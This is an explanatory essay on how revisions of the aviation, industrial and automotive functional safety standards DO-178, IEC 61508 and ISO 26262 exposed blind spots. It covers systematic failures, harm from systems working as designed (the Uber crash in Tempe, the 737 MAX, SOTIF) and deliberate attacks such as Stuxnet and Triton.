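# What Revisions of Early Functional Safety Standards Reveal About Their Blind Spots

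## What functional safety standards are, and how three of them were revised

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system working correctly. Engineers rely on it wherever electronics or software protects people from a hazard, as in chemical plants, railway signalling, car brakes and aircraft controls. A functional safety standard sets requirements for specifying, building, testing and maintaining such systems, and for the evidence that they will not cause harm by behaving wrongly. Among the best known are DO-178 for aircraft software, IEC 61508 for industrial systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Committees of engineers wrote all three and have since revised them, DO-178 three times. Comparing the editions shows the blind spots of the early ones, meaning the hazards, actors, technologies or questions that an early edition did not require its users to address and that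 a later document had to cover.

In a chemical plant, for example, a sensor measures the pressure in a vessel, a controller compares the reading with a limit, and a shutdown valve cuts off the feed when the pressure passes that limit. If any link in that chain fails when the pressure climbs, the vessel may burst. A thicker steel wall would also protect against a burst, but it would not be functional safety, because a wall does not have to respond to anything. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61508, makes the same distinction in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), a short introduction to the standard. Its example is an electric motor, where a heat sensor that cuts the power is functional safety and insulation that withstands the heat is not.

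Engineers specify such a chain in two steps. A hazard analysis determines what the chain must do, for instance close the valve within two seconds of the pressure passing ten bar. A risk assessment determines how dependably it must do this, given how bad the harm would be and how often people are exposed to the hazard. *How functional safety helps to save lives* (Erdmann, 2008) recounts how an overfill switch failed at a fuel depot in Buncefield, England, on 11 December 2005, while workers were pumping fuel into a tank. The spilled fuel vaporised and exploded, and the fire burned for four days, though nobody died.

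IEC 61508 grades dependability in safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only on demand, as the shutdown valve does, SIL 1 means it fails on between one in ten and one in a hundred demands. Each higher level divides both limits by ten, so the lower limit for SIL 4 is one failure in 100,000 demands, the best the standard allows anyone to claim for a single system. If the pressure climbs too high once in ten years and the shutdown fails on one demand in 500, which is within SIL 2, the vessel will burst about once in 5,000 years.

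The other two standards have their own scales. ISO 26262 has automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the most stringent. Engineers assign them based on the severity of the possible injury, the exposure (how often a vehicle is in a situation where the injury could happen) and the controllability (how well the driver or others could still prevent it). The software levels of DO-178 are in the opposite order, from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

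### Random and systematic failure

These standards had to address two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or chance, as when a sensor drifts or a contact corrodes. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but records of many parts give a failure rate that engineers can use in calculations. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or operation. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) explains that such a failure recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer enters the limit for the pressure vessel as 100 bar instead of 10, every vessel with that program lacks protection. Adding a second controller with the same program would help a great deal against wear, but it would not correct the wrong limit.

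*Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) describes such a mistake that went unnoticed for six years. Brazendale worked at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator. At a computer-controlled chemicals plant, a reactor gas valve opened without any command, a vent line ruptured, and noxious gas escaped. The valve itself was not faulty. Investigators eventually found that an installer had left out one ground connection on an interface card, so the card responded to commands meant for a different card. The fault had been there since the control system went into service, but it took a particular combination of plant states to reveal it.

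In HSE's analysis of 34 control-system incidents, the primary cause was the specification in 44%, changes after commissioning in 21%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. Brazendale warned that the sample was too small to be statistically significant, but he cited other studies of software with similar results. If the pattern holds, a calculation that covers only wear misses most of the causes of failure. This is why much of each standard concerns how people work rather than the components they buy. Since 2010, IEC 61508 has also included systematic capability, a measure of confidence that a component is free enough of systematic faults for a given SIL.

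### Why the standards were written

Until the 1980s, process plants mostly used relief valves and trip circuits built from electrical relays, rather than computers, for direct safety duties. A relay can fail in only a few ways, which an engineer can list. Computers could check themselves far more often and were cheaper over their lifetime, but they could fail in many ways that were hard to foresee, and no test at the end of development could cover every combination of inputs. Early installations also had more ordinary problems, which the ILO Encyclopaedia lists as poor planning, inadequate safety requirements, bad workmanship, and documents that did not match what was in the plant.

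HSE issued a booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, in 1981, and fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems in 1987. Feedback on the guidelines showed demand for one standard that any industry could use. German and American bodies were writing their own documents in the same years, and the IEC began work on the general standard, numbered IEC 1508. Brazendale expected the final parts in late 1996 and late 1997. The IEC published four of the seven parts in 1998 and the other three in 2000, by then as IEC 61508. *Safety standards* (Process Engineering, 2002) reports that IEC 61508 had by then replaced the HSE guidance in practice in Britain, although HSE had not yet amended its own documents. The IEC intended IEC 61508 as a basis for standards in particular industries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it to the electronics in road vehicles as ISO 26262.

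Aviation had the same problem at about the same time. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, digital systems were replacing gauges and mechanical linkages in cockpits, and regulators had no consistent way to approve the software inside them. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the same standard as DO-178 and ED-12. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools for avionics, dates it to 1982; RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 1981. The reasoning is close to HSE's. According to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, the industry settled on activities that find and remove design errors during development because there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for them.

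None of these documents is law in itself. The IEC describes its publications as recommendations, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013) recognised DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the agency's regulations. Anyone who claims compliance with a standard, though, must follow its normative text, while its informative text is only guidance. In a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 Part 1 (IEC, 2025), Annex A is informative and gives an example of how to organise documentation, while Annex B is normative and sets how independent the people who check the work must be. DO-178 also distinguishes an objective, which is what the developer must show, from an activity, which is one way of showing it.

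### The editions

The title page of RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), known as DO-178B, lists the committees that prepared it. A different RTCA committee, SC-205, wrote DO-178C, according to Patmos' *DO-178C Introduction*, a page by someone who worked on that standard. The foreword of ISO 26262, published by ISO as *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), lists the committee and the main changes.

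| Edition | Date | Committee | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | 1982 | RTCA with EUROCAE | First common basis for approving aircraft software |
| DO-178A | 1985 | RTCA with EUROCAE | Amount of work depends on how critical the software is |
| DO-178B | 1 December 1992 | RTCA SC-167, EUROCAE WG-12 | Complete rewrite around objectives; levels A to E |
| DO-178C | 13 December 2011 | RTCA SC-205 with EUROCAE | Clearer text; separate documents for newer development methods |
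| IEC 61508, first edition | 1998 and 2000 | IEC SC 65A | First international standard for any industry; SILs |
| IEC 61508, second edition | April 2010 | IEC SC 65A | Systematic capability; hostile acts enter the hazard analysis |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote closed 13 November 2026 | IEC SC 65A | Scope clarified on AI, human factors and security |
| ISO 26262, first edition | 2011 | ISO/TC 22/SC 3 | IEC 61508 adapted to passenger cars; ASILs |
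| ISO 26262, second edition | 2018 | ISO/TC 22/SC 32 | Trucks, buses and motorcycles; guidance on semiconductors |

An old edition can remain relevant after a new one appears. The FAA's current circular, *AC 20-115D*, includes guidance for modifying software approved under DO-178, DO-178A or DO-178B.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. The IEC circulated a draft on 14 February 2025, and voting on it closed on 9 May. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* and *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, entries in a standards catalogue, give 13 November 2026 as the close of the final votes on Part 1 and on Part 2, which covers hardware. The Part 1 entry still lists the edition as in development. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British group of companies that use the standard, forecasts publication in early 2027. That forecast may be out of date, because the page still lists the 2025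 draft as due in early 2026. The 2010 edition remains current until the IEC publishes the new one.

### Reading a redline

A redline is a published version of a standard that marks the changes from the previous edition. IEC (2010), the redline of IEC 61508 Part 1, shows additions and deletions in red, with deletions struck through. ISO marks additions in green and deletions in red, and does not mark small changes such as punctuation. Plain-text copies lose these markings and can mislead. In one, the committee for ISO 26262 appears as "SC 332", which is the old "SC 3" and the new "SC 32" run together. The IEC also sells a commented version, in which numbers beside the text refer to an expert's explanation of the most important changes.

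The 1998 introduction to the IEC standard explained that the committee had considered the concept of fail safe (a design that goes into a harmless state when it breaks) inappropriate because the standard had to cover systems of every degree of complexity. The IEC redline shows this explanation struck out and replaced with 2010 text that allows fail-safe and "inherently safe" principles as long as the design meets the relevant requirements.

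Text that a revision leaves unchanged can matter as much as the text it changes. The 1998 introduction described the framework as "sufficiently robust and comprehensive to cater for future developments". The committee kept those words in 2010 and again in the 2025 draft, which adds a scope item on artificial intelligence.

In 2018 ISO removed a sentence from the scope of ISO 26262 Part 1 that said the standard does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. This deletion did not extend the standard to nominal performance, because the scope still limits it to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour.

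### Four kinds of change

Grouping the changes by reason is more useful than going clause by clause. Some add something the earlier edition deliberately left out, some address technology that arrived later, some replace an assumption that proved false, and some clarify text that readers could not interpret.

A deliberate exclusion is a blind spot that a standard's writers knew about and left out of its scope. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 applied only to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The 2018 edition applies to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. A revision may also reverse an exclusion only in part. In 1998 the IEC excluded precautions against unauthorised people who might damage a safety system. In 2010 it kept that exclusion but added an item just above it requiring engineers to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" in their hazard and risk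 analysis.

Much of the material added to DO-178 in 2011 covers technology that avionics developers adopted after DO-178B was published in 1992. By the 2000s they were using object-oriented programming and model-based design, in which engineers draw a model of the software's behaviour and may generate code from it. DO-178B had no clear guidance for either, although object-oriented programming was already well known outside avionics in 1992. RTCA responded with supplements, each of which adapts the objectives of DO-178C to one development method without changing the core text.

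False assumptions are harder to document because committees seldom write their assumptions down. The 1982 edition of DO-178 did not distinguish between critical and non-critical systems, as though the same amount of work would suit all aircraft software. Users found that it did not, and the 1985 edition tied the effort to the criticality of the software. This account comes from Rapita Systems, written four decades later. The assumption is inferred from what the later edition changed, as most assumptions behind early standards have to be.

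Revisions prompted by unclear text are easier to trace. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) has a chapter on "unclear descriptions" in DO-178B that the new edition rewrote. They include the passages on robustness, credit for past service, and deactivated code, as well as the definition of the standard's strictest test-coverage measure. Deactivated code is code that a developer deliberately leaves in the product but switches off in some configurations. These passages needed rewriting even without any change in aircraft, because two competent engineers could read the same requirement and do different work.

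The kind of change matters most when judging whether a gap was an oversight. An exclusion written into a standard's scope shows that its writers knew about the matter. ISO's deleted sentence on nominal performance named adaptive cruise control, so its writers had plainly thought about driver assistance and decided, for whatever reason, that it belonged elsewhere.

An omission is weaker evidence, because a subject can be left out of a standard even if people had thought of it. Neither the 1998 nor the 2010 scope of IEC 61508 Part 1 mentions artificial intelligence. But in 1995, three years before the first edition came out, Brazendale ended his account of the draft by listing the work still to be done, and the first task was to bring "emerging technologies such as fuzzy logic, expert systems" into the framework.

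## Harm when nothing has failed

The first edition of ISO 26262 covered only hazards caused by malfunctions. The reasoning was that if engineers control wear, design mistakes and programming errors, the system will behave as specified and people will be safe. This holds as long as the specified behaviour is enough to keep people safe.

*Chapter 33. Control* of *What Went Wrong?*, a book on accidents in process plants, describes an alarm with an inadequate specification. A plant kept a water supply for firefighting, and a low-pressure alarm told staff when to switch to another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm never sounded. The alarm had no fault, but its designers had measured pressure when they wanted to know whether water was available.

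### The nominal-performance exclusion

The first edition of ISO 26262 explicitly excluded harm of this kind. According to the scope of its part on hazard analysis, the standard "does not address the nominal performance of E/E [electrical and electronic] systems" (ISO, 2011). The exclusion applied even to systems with their own performance standards, such as active and passive safety systems, brakes and adaptive cruise control. ISO 26262 therefore covers a brake controller that releases the brakes because of corrupted memory, but not a brake system that works exactly as designed and needs too long a distance to stop the car.

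The introduction to the same edition, though, listed driver assistance among the new functions that made system safety engineering more important. The standard covered a cruise control that accelerates because of a software error, but not one that works as designed but doesn't detect a stationary car ahead.

ISO deleted the sentence from Part 1 in 2018 but kept the exclusion in other parts. The redline of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018), which covers management, strikes out only the second half of the sentence, which mentioned other performance standards and gave examples. The shortened sentence also appears in the new edition of the part on hazard analysis, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), and in ISO's Part 9 on safety analyses. It is also in the scope of Part 11, the guidance on semiconductors that was new in 2018 (ISO, 2018). The deletion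 from Part 1 was probably tidying, since that part contains only vocabulary, and the foreword does not list it among the fourteen main changes.

The shorter sentence is also clearer, because readers no longer have to work out what the examples imply. ISO's catalogue now lists Part 3 as "International Standard to be revised", so a third edition may change the sentence again.

### Why driver assistance broke the assumption

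Engineers can specify nearly everything an airbag must do. It must inflate within a few hundredths of a second when the car decelerates in a certain way, and otherwise stay folded. Almost any dangerous behaviour therefore departs from the specification and counts as a fault. But driver assistance and automated driving respond to whatever is on the road, and nobody can list everything that might be there.

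A requirement for a camera that detects pedestrians is therefore usually a performance figure, such as detecting 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians in a set of test recordings. Even if the camera and its software meet this requirement, they will eventually miss someone on the road, and they will miss people more often if those people look different from the ones in the recordings. Neither the camera's failure rate nor a code review gives any warning of this, because the camera is in good order and the code matches its design.

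Making the software more sensitive helps only up to a point, because the car will then brake for shadows and plastic bags and may be hit from behind. Engineers have to balance missed hazards against false alarms. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) modelled a safety monitor that can make both kinds of error. They found that when records show how often the monitor erred but not which kind of error it made, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to use the data cautiously.

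Production cars have had fatal accidents of this type. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, counts at least two in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, did not recognise an obstacle and the driver did not react. One obstacle was a truck crossing at an intersection and the other was a metal guardrail.

### The crash in Tempe

In the best-documented case, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline drawn from the car's data.

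The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal for that class and the object's previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from her movement if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

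| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
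| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. The car was a little more than 20 metres from her and needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber allowed the software.

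The car's next actions also followed its design. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. By the end of it, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. For that case, Uber had specified a warning sound and a gradual slowdown instead of full braking to soften the impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

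The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the radar had picked up Herzberg about 350 feet away. The investigators wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when it cannot avoid a collision. The company told the investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

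Uber's system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace.

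The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. The crash also did not test ISO 26262, because the standard applies to series-production vehicles and this was a development car. But the crash does show that a car can kill someone while its sensors and software all work as designed.

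### Safety of the intended functionality

The ISO subcommittee responsible for ISO 26262 covered this kind of harm in a separate document, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO/PAS 21448). It came out in 2019, ten months after the crash in Tempe, but a working draft already existed in February 2017, so the crash did not prompt it. ISO released it as a publicly available specification, a form it uses to publish guidance before a full standard is ready. ISO withdrew it in June 2022, when the full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it.

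Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, means there is no unreasonable risk from a function that works as built but is inadequate. The 2019 definition also covered "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver mistaking a lane-keeping system for a self-driving car. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) distinguishes two sources of inadequacy. The function may be insufficiently specified for the whole vehicle, as when Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Or an element inside the system may be insufficiently specified or perform too poorly, like the software that kept changing how it classified Herzberg.

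The method starts from scenarios, which are sequences of events on the road. ISO divides them into four areas according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that are not hazardous, Area 2 the known hazardous ones, Area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and Area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous. The aim is to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

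Low sun that dazzles a camera is a known hazardous scenario. The team reproduces it on a test track and in simulation and measures how often the function reacts wrongly. It may then add a radar, rewrite the software or prevent drivers from using the function in those conditions. When further tests show that the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario counts as safe. A draft of the standard has a clause on "acceptability of residual risk due to known hazardous scenarios".

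A team cannot design tests for scenarios it does not know, but it can drive long distances in the conditions for which it designed the function, vary simulated traffic at random and combine conditions that rarely occur together. If the function reacts wrongly, the team investigates, and the scenario is then known and can be handled like the low sun. The search continues after the car goes on sale, because customers will meet situations that the test drivers did not.

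Nobody can count the unknown scenarios, because nobody can list them. Even with a list, the count would depend on how finely scenarios are divided. A child running out from behind a parked van is one scenario, or thousands if each change in the van's colour, the rain or the child's speed makes a new one. Test driving measures how often something goes wrong, but very different sets of unknown scenarios can produce the same rate.

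Suppose one car has a single hazardous scenario that occurs once in 10,000 miles, and a second car has 1,000, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles. Both will have about ten dangerous events in 100,000 miles of testing. In the first car, all ten have the same cause, and one repair removes the danger. In the second, nearly all ten will have different causes, and repairing all of them leaves about 990 scenarios and 99% of the risk. If almost every event in testing has a new cause, many more causes probably remain. This inference holds only for roads and weather like those in the tests.

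Driving many miles is a weak substitute for thinking about what people do on the road. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before one of its cars hit a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. Pedestrians regularly do this, as the NTSB remarked, so an ordinary list of what happens on city streets would have included it.

### Aircraft software and the 737 MAX

The same gap exists in aviation at the point where the engineers responsible for an aircraft system give software developers their requirements. DO-178 then has the developers check the software requirements against the system requirements, the design against the software requirements, and the code against the design. The tests also come from the requirements, so they can show only that the software meets them. If the system requirements had set the pressure vessel's limit at 100 bar, the code and the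 tests would both have used 100 bar, and the software could have met every objective at level A.

Under DO-178, developers who add a requirement that does not follow from the system requirements must report it to the people who assess the system's safety. However, another document, ARP4754, covers whether the system requirements are right. The engineering society SAE first published it in 1996.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX were only partly software failures, though people often describe them that way. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave readings that were far too high, so something had failed. A program called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the new model handle like earlier 737s, used only that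 sensor, although the aircraft carried two. MCAS responded to the false angle as its requirements specified, by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. When the pilots corrected this and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Checking the MCAS code against its requirements would not have revealed the danger, because the requirements themselves allowed the program to act on a single sensor and to act repeatedly. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it, and that rating made a single sensor acceptable. Because a sensor gave false readings in both accidents, they are weaker evidence than Tempe for harm without any failure, but they are good evidence that software can meet its requirements and still bring down an aircraft.

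In November 2020 the FAA ordered changes that airlines had to make before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again. The revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors, does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. Boeing had to change the software's requirements, while DO-178C stayed as it was.

The wider changes also concerned the whole aircraft. In December 2023 SAE published new editions of ARP4754 and its companion on safety assessment, ARP4761. The companion now includes a method for tracing how one failure spreads through connected systems. On the Lion Air flight, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning and warnings about speed and altitude. Congress had already passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without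 a command from the pilot.

In August 2024 the FAA amended its general rule on the safety of systems in large airliners. The rule now prohibits any design in which a single failure can have a catastrophic result, a principle that previously appeared in its guidance. Much of the amendment came from advice that an industry committee had given the FAA long before the accidents. The prohibition would not necessarily have caught MCAS, because it depends on the manufacturer rating the result as catastrophic, and Boeing had not done so.

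### How often the specification is at fault

Tempe and the 737 MAX don't show how common this kind of harm is. The HSE analysis that Brazendale reported was an attempt to measure this, and 44% of the control-system incidents in it had their primary cause in the specification. HSE published the analysis as a booklet in 1995 and left it unchanged in the second edition, *Out of control* (2003).

According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, HSE's staff described some of the 34 incidents in detail and summarised a further 22 with their primary and secondary causes. They gave each incident one primary cause, named after the stage in the system's life when the decisive mistake occurred. In 22 of the 34 incidents, about two-thirds, the primary cause existed before the system went into service.

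Even if the 34 cases were a random sample of all control-system incidents, the true share caused mainly by poor specification could plausibly be anywhere between about 30% and 60%. But HSE did not choose them at random. It wanted to raise awareness and chose cases in which "obvious defects could have been prevented", which probably favours mistakes that are easy to recognise afterwards. Choosing a single primary cause for each incident also takes judgement, because a poor specification and a careless modification often contribute to the same accident.

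The 44% also doesn't measure how often people are harmed when nothing has failed. A specification can be inadequate because it omits what the system should do when a sensor breaks, as with MCAS, and functional safety standards have always covered that case. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a method that looks for departures from a specification will miss many accidents unless someone also questions the specification.

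### The case for a standard that covers only faults

The exclusion in ISO 26262 can reasonably be defended because faults and inadequate performance call for different work. An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers should guard against a malfunction, but it does not specify a camera's range, and reviewing the code more rigorously would not extend that range. Performance also differs between functions, so a single standard would have needed separate targets for braking distance, airbag timing and cyclist recognition. A note in the scope of Part 1 allows for this by mentioning that other, application-specific standards can complement ISO 26262.

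Manufacturers now have such a pair of standards. The British Standards Institution, which publishes both in Britain, describes SOTIF as distinct from functional safety during system failures, which ISO 26262 covers. Engineers can apply the two together, and ISO/PAS 8800 has since extended both to AI in vehicles.

The defence is weaker for the years before the second document existed, because it assumes that somebody else is dealing with performance. In 2011 that was a fair assumption for brakes, which had long had performance standards, but not for software that interprets a street. ISO published its guidance eight years later. When the NTSB reported on Tempe in November 2019, the US road safety regulator still had no mandatory standard for automated driving, or even for automatic emergency braking, and had proposed no test for the minimum performance of an automated driving system.

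The boundary is also less firm than the defence implies. ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour by reference to what the designers intended. If Uber's specification had required the car to recognise every pedestrian on the road, the car's treatment of Herzberg would have been a systematic failure, covered by a fault standard. Because the design did not consider people away from crosswalks, the same behaviour counts as a limit of performance. A company could thus move a hazard from one standard to the other by requiring less of the car in its specification. This does little harm if the company applies both standards, but if it applies only ISO 26262, a less demanding specification leaves it with fewer faults to look for.

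ISO 21448 itself excludes established functions such as airbags and stability control, for which the industry already has trusted ways of checking the design. It also excludes feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use of a system. The standard covers a driver who misunderstands a lane-keeping system, but not one who deliberately defeats its safeguards.

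## Deliberate attack

Unlike a driver who defeats a lane-keeping system's safeguards, usually for convenience, someone who attacks a refinery may want to cause the accident that its safety system exists to prevent. The first edition of IEC 61508 left out precautions against such attackers. The second edition reversed part of that exclusion, and the third goes no further.

### The scope clauses compared

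In the 1998 scope of Part 1, this exclusion was item j, the last of ten. The IEC redline shows fourteen items in the 2010 scope, and two of the four new ones concern security.

| Subject | 1998 | 2010 | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious acts in the hazard and risk analysis | No item | Required (item k) | Required (item l) |
| Precautions against unauthorised people | Not covered (item j) | Not covered (item l) | Not covered (item m) |
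| Security policies and services | No item | Not specified (item m) | Not specified (item n) |

The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the relevant clauses. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 required engineers to identify hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they found such action foreseeable, they "should" analyse the security threats, and if they found threats, they "should" analyse the system's vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. In an IEC standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company could therefore identify sabotage as a hazard, skip the security analysis, and still comply.

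Part 2, on hardware, does not mention security. Under Part 3, suppliers need only record in a component's safety manual any security measures they have taken.

The 2025 draft of the third edition keeps all three items almost word for word. The exclusion still refers to "k) above", although malicious acts had moved to item l. In a new paragraph near the start of the scope, the IEC states that the standard sets no normative requirements on malicious action outside the hazard and risk analysis, but calls it "essential" to take protective measures throughout the system's life if an assessment finds a foreseeable threat. The Genorma abstract of the final version includes the limit but not the sentence about protective measures, though an abstract need not reproduce the whole scope.

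### Why the first edition excluded attackers

The 1998 scope does not explain the exclusion, but the equipment of the time suggests a reason. Most plant controllers exchanged signals only with their own sensors and valves, so an attacker had to get into the plant, and another department handled guards and locks. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, attributes the later concern with security to programmable logic and to the networks that companies now use to monitor and control safety systems.

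Isolation was never as complete as it looked. A 2015 report on nuclear power plant security by Chatham House, a British policy institute, found undocumented internet connections, devices that still had their factory passwords, and operators charging phones from USB ports in control rooms.

The other likely reason is that the standard's calculations do not account for deliberate attack. Suppose two separate safety systems protect the pressure vessel and each fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying these rates predicts that both will fail on the same demand about once in a million, but only if whatever disables one system does not affect the other. Engineers use experience to allow for common cause failures, such as those due to floods or shared power supplies, but they have no comparable experience of intruders.

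Suppose also that, at any given moment, an intruder has disabled both systems in one plant out of 10,000. The chance that both fail on a demand is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated chance. Making both systems ten times as dependable would barely change this, because almost all the risk now comes from the intruder. The figure of one plant in 10,000 is invented, and nobody can measure the real one reliably, because intruders hide and change their methods when defences improve.

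An attacker can also choose when the vessel needs protection. The earlier estimate of one burst in 5,000 years combined the usual frequency of high pressure with the shutdown's chance of failing. Neither number applies when an attacker controls both the feed and the shutdown, because they can disable the shutdown and raise the pressure at the same time. An attack may also cause gradual damage. If engineers expect a reactor to overheat once a year and malicious software makes it overheat every day, the materials may wear out early and invalidate the safety analysis, even if every shutdown works.

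Software faults matter more too. A fault that only one in a billion combinations of inputs can trigger will hardly ever cause harm in normal use, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it at will. The risk then depends on the attacker's skill and effort, as it does in the theft and misuse of AI models. Software may deserve its systematic capability rating until someone exploits a vulnerability in it. *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3*, a message to a system safety mailing list, therefore proposes that assessors check whether software will keep its rating under attack.

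### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran. Most accounts describe how it changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, but according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an earlier version attacked the protection system instead. Langner is a consultant on industrial control system security.

The centrifuges at Natanz broke down often. When one began to vibrate, the protection system closed three valves to isolate it, and the other centrifuges kept running. If the system isolated several in the same group, the gas pressure there rose, and another valve released the excess. Even a moderate rise in pressure increases the stress on a centrifuge's rotor.

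*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, describes the attack step by step, based on their analysis of the earliest known version. The program waited, for about 30 days in some cases, until the plant was running steadily, and then recorded the normal sensor readings. It played the recording back to the controller, so that the protection system's own program kept receiving normal readings, while it closed the valves on most of the centrifuges in up to six groups. It let the pressure change for up to two hours, opened most of the remaining valves for a few minutes, and then repeated the whole sequence.

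The plant's network probably had no internet connection. Stuxnet spread in the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. People carried these files on removable drives or sent them to each other. An infected machine on the network could then pass updates to the rest. Nobody knows how much damage this version did. The attackers later switched to changing the centrifuges' speed, which suggests that the valve attack had not fully achieved their aims.

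Stuxnet did not cause the 2010 change to IEC 61508. The revision was under way by 2005, when Ron Bell's *Introduction to IEC 61508* mentioned issues the committee was considering. By January 2008 Bell was leading the project, and he told Erdmann that the changes had to rest mainly on comments the committee had received. The IEC published the second edition on 30 April 2010, and security researchers discovered Stuxnet that June.

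The attack had begun while the committee was at work. Stuxnet's developers registered its control servers in November 2005. Two years later, somebody submitted a copy of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service, but no antivirus company recognised it. The committee was probably responding to a more general concern, since the new item k cites the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems.

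### Triton

In 2017 attackers targeted a Schneider Electric Triconex controller designed to shut down a refinery in an emergency. According to the FBI, their malware, known as Triton, altered the firmware of Triconex controllers in memory and was meant to make safety systems stop working or operate unsafely.

According to Fortune (2022), a US indictment accuses Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with the Russian defence ministry, of hacking the refinery with others between May and September 2017. The indictment does not name the refinery, but the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, and Hart Energy reports that others had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea. The refinery's work with sulphur carried a risk of explosion.

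The intruders first gained access to the system that operators use to run the plant. They could have stopped production from there, but they went on to the safety controllers. Tripwire reports that the security company FireEye took this as a sign that they wanted to cause as much damage as possible. Plants keep the safety system separate so that it still works if the control system goes wrong. An intruder who reaches both can create a dangerous condition and keep the safety system from shutting the plant down.

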